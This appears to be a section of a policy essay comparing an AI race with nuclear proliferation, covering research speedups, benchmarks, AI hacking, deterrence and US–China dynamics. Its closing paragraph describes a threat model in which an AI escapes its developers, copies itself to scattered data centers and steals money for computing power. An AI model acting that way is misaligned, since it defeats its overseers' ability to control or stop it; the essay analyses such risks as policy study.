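The time needed to copy a model or disperse chips matters less if rivals have years of warning. Automated AI research could take away those years of warning. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. They write that even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

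Suppose a project is two years of ordinary progress away from something its rivals would fight to prevent. If progress became ten times faster, the project would get there in about ten weeks. North Korea's reprocessing in 2003 took more than twice that long, and the Bush administration was still arguing about its policy when the reprocessing ended. At that speed, a four-month lead, the usual gap in 2026, would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace.

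Mozilla estimates how much AI can do by itself using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, counted in human working time. By Mozilla's calculation, closed models manage tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours, and that length doubles every 5.5 months. If the trend continued, they would reach a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, in roughly two years. People would still need to check the work of a model that fails half the time, and a month-long task is only part of a research program.

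PostTrainBench bears more directly on AI research because it tests whether an AI agent can improve a smaller model by training it further. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's description of its model, lists scores of 36.6 for Kimi K3, 41.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 34.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, scored 28.4. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software jobs, GPT-5.5 scored 14 and Kimi K3 scored 42 about three months later.

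There are good reasons to discount these numbers. Moonshot ran many of the tests itself and chose which ones to publish. It used weaker chips for PostTrainBench than the official setup uses, and it ran different models with different supporting software. Claude Fable 5 may have scored too low on SWE-Marathon because its safeguards interrupted 35 percent of the tasks. Both tests also give the model a defined goal and a score, which makes them easier than deciding what research is worth doing.

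Still, the results suggest that AI agents can do a growing share of the engineering in AI research, and that this ability isn't limited to one company or country. The results don't come close to showing the fully autonomous research that Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion.

Automated research would not make a project impossible to attack, because AI researchers need chips too. If 64 accelerators could run 100 AI researchers at once, which is only a guess, 10,000 researchers would need 6,400 accelerators and about 13 megawatts, plus far more for their experiments. The danger for an attacker is running out of time to act, as Washington did in 2003.

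### Defenses and retaliation

An AI project might also protect itself by giving its owner better weapons or defenses. The strongest 2026 evidence is about hacking. AISI reports that two closed models released that April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. In one of its tests, a model has to break through a simulated company network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way before it stalled. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good result doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded system.

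A state with much better hacking tools could threaten to retaliate against power grids and banks, much as North Korea threatens Seoul with artillery. Hendrycks and colleagues think these systems are easy to attack because operators often leave their software unpatched for years. An AI developer can update its own systems much faster, so its data center may be safer from hackers than the grid that supplies its power.

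Good defenses at AI companies could make a crisis more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A rival that wanted to slow a project would then have no option short of war.

An AI can also give its owner a secret advantage. On December 2, 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. But the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings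 spark confusion*, reported that experts had seen no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The companies disclosed their discoveries, but a government that made a more serious one could keep it secret and read its rivals' messages.

None of this would make a state safe from a nuclear-armed rival unless its AI could defeat the rival's arsenal. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others by cyberattack or with new drones, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize their nuclear weapons.

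Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment doubt that AI will bring the second kind of advantage soon. In an interview with Rodriguez, they described three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate: destroy all its weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles. AI could help with each, for example by searching satellite images for mobile launchers or combining data from thousands of underwater sensors to look for submarines.

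But the attacker would need near certainty, which Lalwani and Winter-Levy think is extremely hard to get. Sea water blocks radar, modern submarines are quieter than the ocean around them, and a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. The other side can respond cheaply with decoys, netting over roads and recordings of submarine noise. Nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target, so a president would have to trust an untested system with the survival of the country. Delaney also thinks dozens of warheads might survive even an attack planned by an early superintelligence. The Modern War Institute article predicts that AI will speed up the contest between hiding and finding weapons and help both sides.

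Winter-Levy worries most that AI could improve faster than other governments can adapt, which could leave their arsenals vulnerable for a while. Those governments might not know, because satellites cannot detect a rival's better analysis of existing intelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to build human-level or better AI is less stable than a nuclear standoff. In the paper's model of the standoff, a state gains by striking first only if the prize is worth more than

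(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike wipes out the other side's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the strike. Take I as 1 and D as 100. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, the prize has to be worth about 12. At 50 percent it has to be worth 102, and at 10 percent, 910. Two well-protected arsenals therefore make waiting safe. In the paper's version of the AI race, waiting isn't safe, because the winner dominates the loser in every field and has no retaliation to fear. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers as well.

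The conclusion depends on the assumption that AI can defeat nuclear deterrence. If Lalwani and Winter-Levy are right, the loser of the AI race keeps its warheads and can still refuse demands that threaten its survival. Their argument doesn't cover the danger of losing control of AI, since a nuclear threat can't deter a system that its own makers don't control. Fear of such a system gives a rival a reason to attack the project even if the rival's own arsenal is safe.

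Those who doubt that AI would let one country dominate the others currently have the stronger case. The calculated odds of destroying all sixty of North Korea's warheads are already poor, and China and Russia have many more. But governments act on what they fear, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that rivals may take the threat of a decisive AI advantage more seriously as AI progresses, even though nobody knows whether such an advantage is technically possible.

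### The United States and China

One could argue that the United States and China passed the point of no return long before either had a serious AI project. Both have nuclear arsenals that would survive an attack, so neither can take anything important from the other by force without suffering unacceptable damage. On this view, China became too dangerous to attack some years after its 1964 nuclear test, and the milestones above matter only for countries without nuclear weapons.

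Winter-Levy's account of deterrence partly supports this. He says the side willing to run the greater risk tends to prevail between nuclear powers, whatever the balance of economic and military strength. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on anything Russia cares about enough. The United States or China would probably care that much about a missile strike on one of its major data centers.

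The protection is weaker against milder attacks. A threat to use nuclear weapons over a corrupted training run would be hard to believe. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda for protecting AI, calls the lack of a clear American posture on deterring theft and sabotage of AI a "significant gap". The responses it suggests include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which are far less severe than nuclear retaliation.

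*AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that clusters of data centers serving the military will become plausible targets, and lists several ways to damage them without bombs. A rival could interfere with satellites, networks or the supply of parts. It could also run propaganda campaigns that stir up existing local opposition to data centers and to the power and water projects they need. Such a campaign might delay a site by a year without anyone admitting responsibility.

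Winter-Levy's reasoning also leaves open which side would care more. A government that believed its rival was about to gain permanent control over it might accept a greater risk of nuclear war than the rival would. The two governments might disagree about the stakes, since American officials could regard a data center as an ordinary business while Chinese officials saw it as a threat to their survival.

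The view is therefore right that neither country can expect to end the other's AI program by force, but wrong that neither can delay it.

Few weaker states have AI projects that a great power would need to bomb. A country without nuclear weapons usually buys its advanced chips from companies that depend on American technology, so Washington could cut off the supply first. Many of the largest sites outside the United States and China also belong to American companies. The data centers that Iran hit in the Gulf were Amazon's. Other potential targets are in countries such as Japan or South Korea, which the United States has promised to defend. Force might be a practical option against a state with smuggled chips, no nuclear weapons and no strong ally, but such a state would have trouble reaching the frontier.

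### Where the comparison fails

The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 because aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the air. According to the Modern War Institute article, some senior officials still refused to believe it. There is no comparable way to detect superintelligence. North Korea's 2006 test settled whether it could build a bomb, but governments might argue for months over whether a model was superintelligent, even inside the country that built it.

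A nuclear weapon needs a minimum amount of fissile material, but AI has no equivalent threshold. Delaney points out that nothing special happens if the United States reaches superintelligence a week before China. The size of the lead matters more, and a state can be far ahead one year and level with its rival the next, so an apparent point of no return could be temporary.

AI models may also take a long time to change the balance of power, whereas the bomb's effect was immediate and visible at Hiroshima. The Modern War Institute article cites Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, for the view that general-purpose technologies such as electricity take years or decades to have that effect. Using such a technology best may matter more than having it first. If AI follows that pattern, rivals would have much longer to respond than in the fastest scenarios.

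Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the plutonium North Korea extracted in 2003 will in practice remain usable indefinitely. Chips fail or become obsolete within several years. If a state loses access to new chips and a fifth of its stock drops out each year, it has about half left after three years. If a rival that started with the same amount of compute doubles its total every year, the isolated state ends up with about 6 percent of the rival's total. An embargo could therefore undo much of an AI lead in a few years, whereas decades of sanctions have not removed a single North Korean warhead. This would not hold for a state that can make its own chips, as China is trying to do.

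The North Korean state owned its reactor and plutonium, whereas companies own most of the leading AI models and make decisions that governments would otherwise make. Moonshot and Amazon chose to publish their weights, which could then spread around the world without a foreign buyer or a secret shipment. Threatening a government may do little if it doesn't control the company or doesn't know what the company has built. But companies need customers, investors and chips, so other governments can put pressure on them in ways that never worked on Kim Jong Un.

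A stored warhead also can't move itself, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that escapes its developers, copies itself to scattered data centers and steals money to pay for more computing power, much as North Korea steals cryptocurrency. Its developers would be no more able to stop it than a foreign air force would. It would still need chips and electricity, but it could use other people's, in buildings no government would be willing to bomb.
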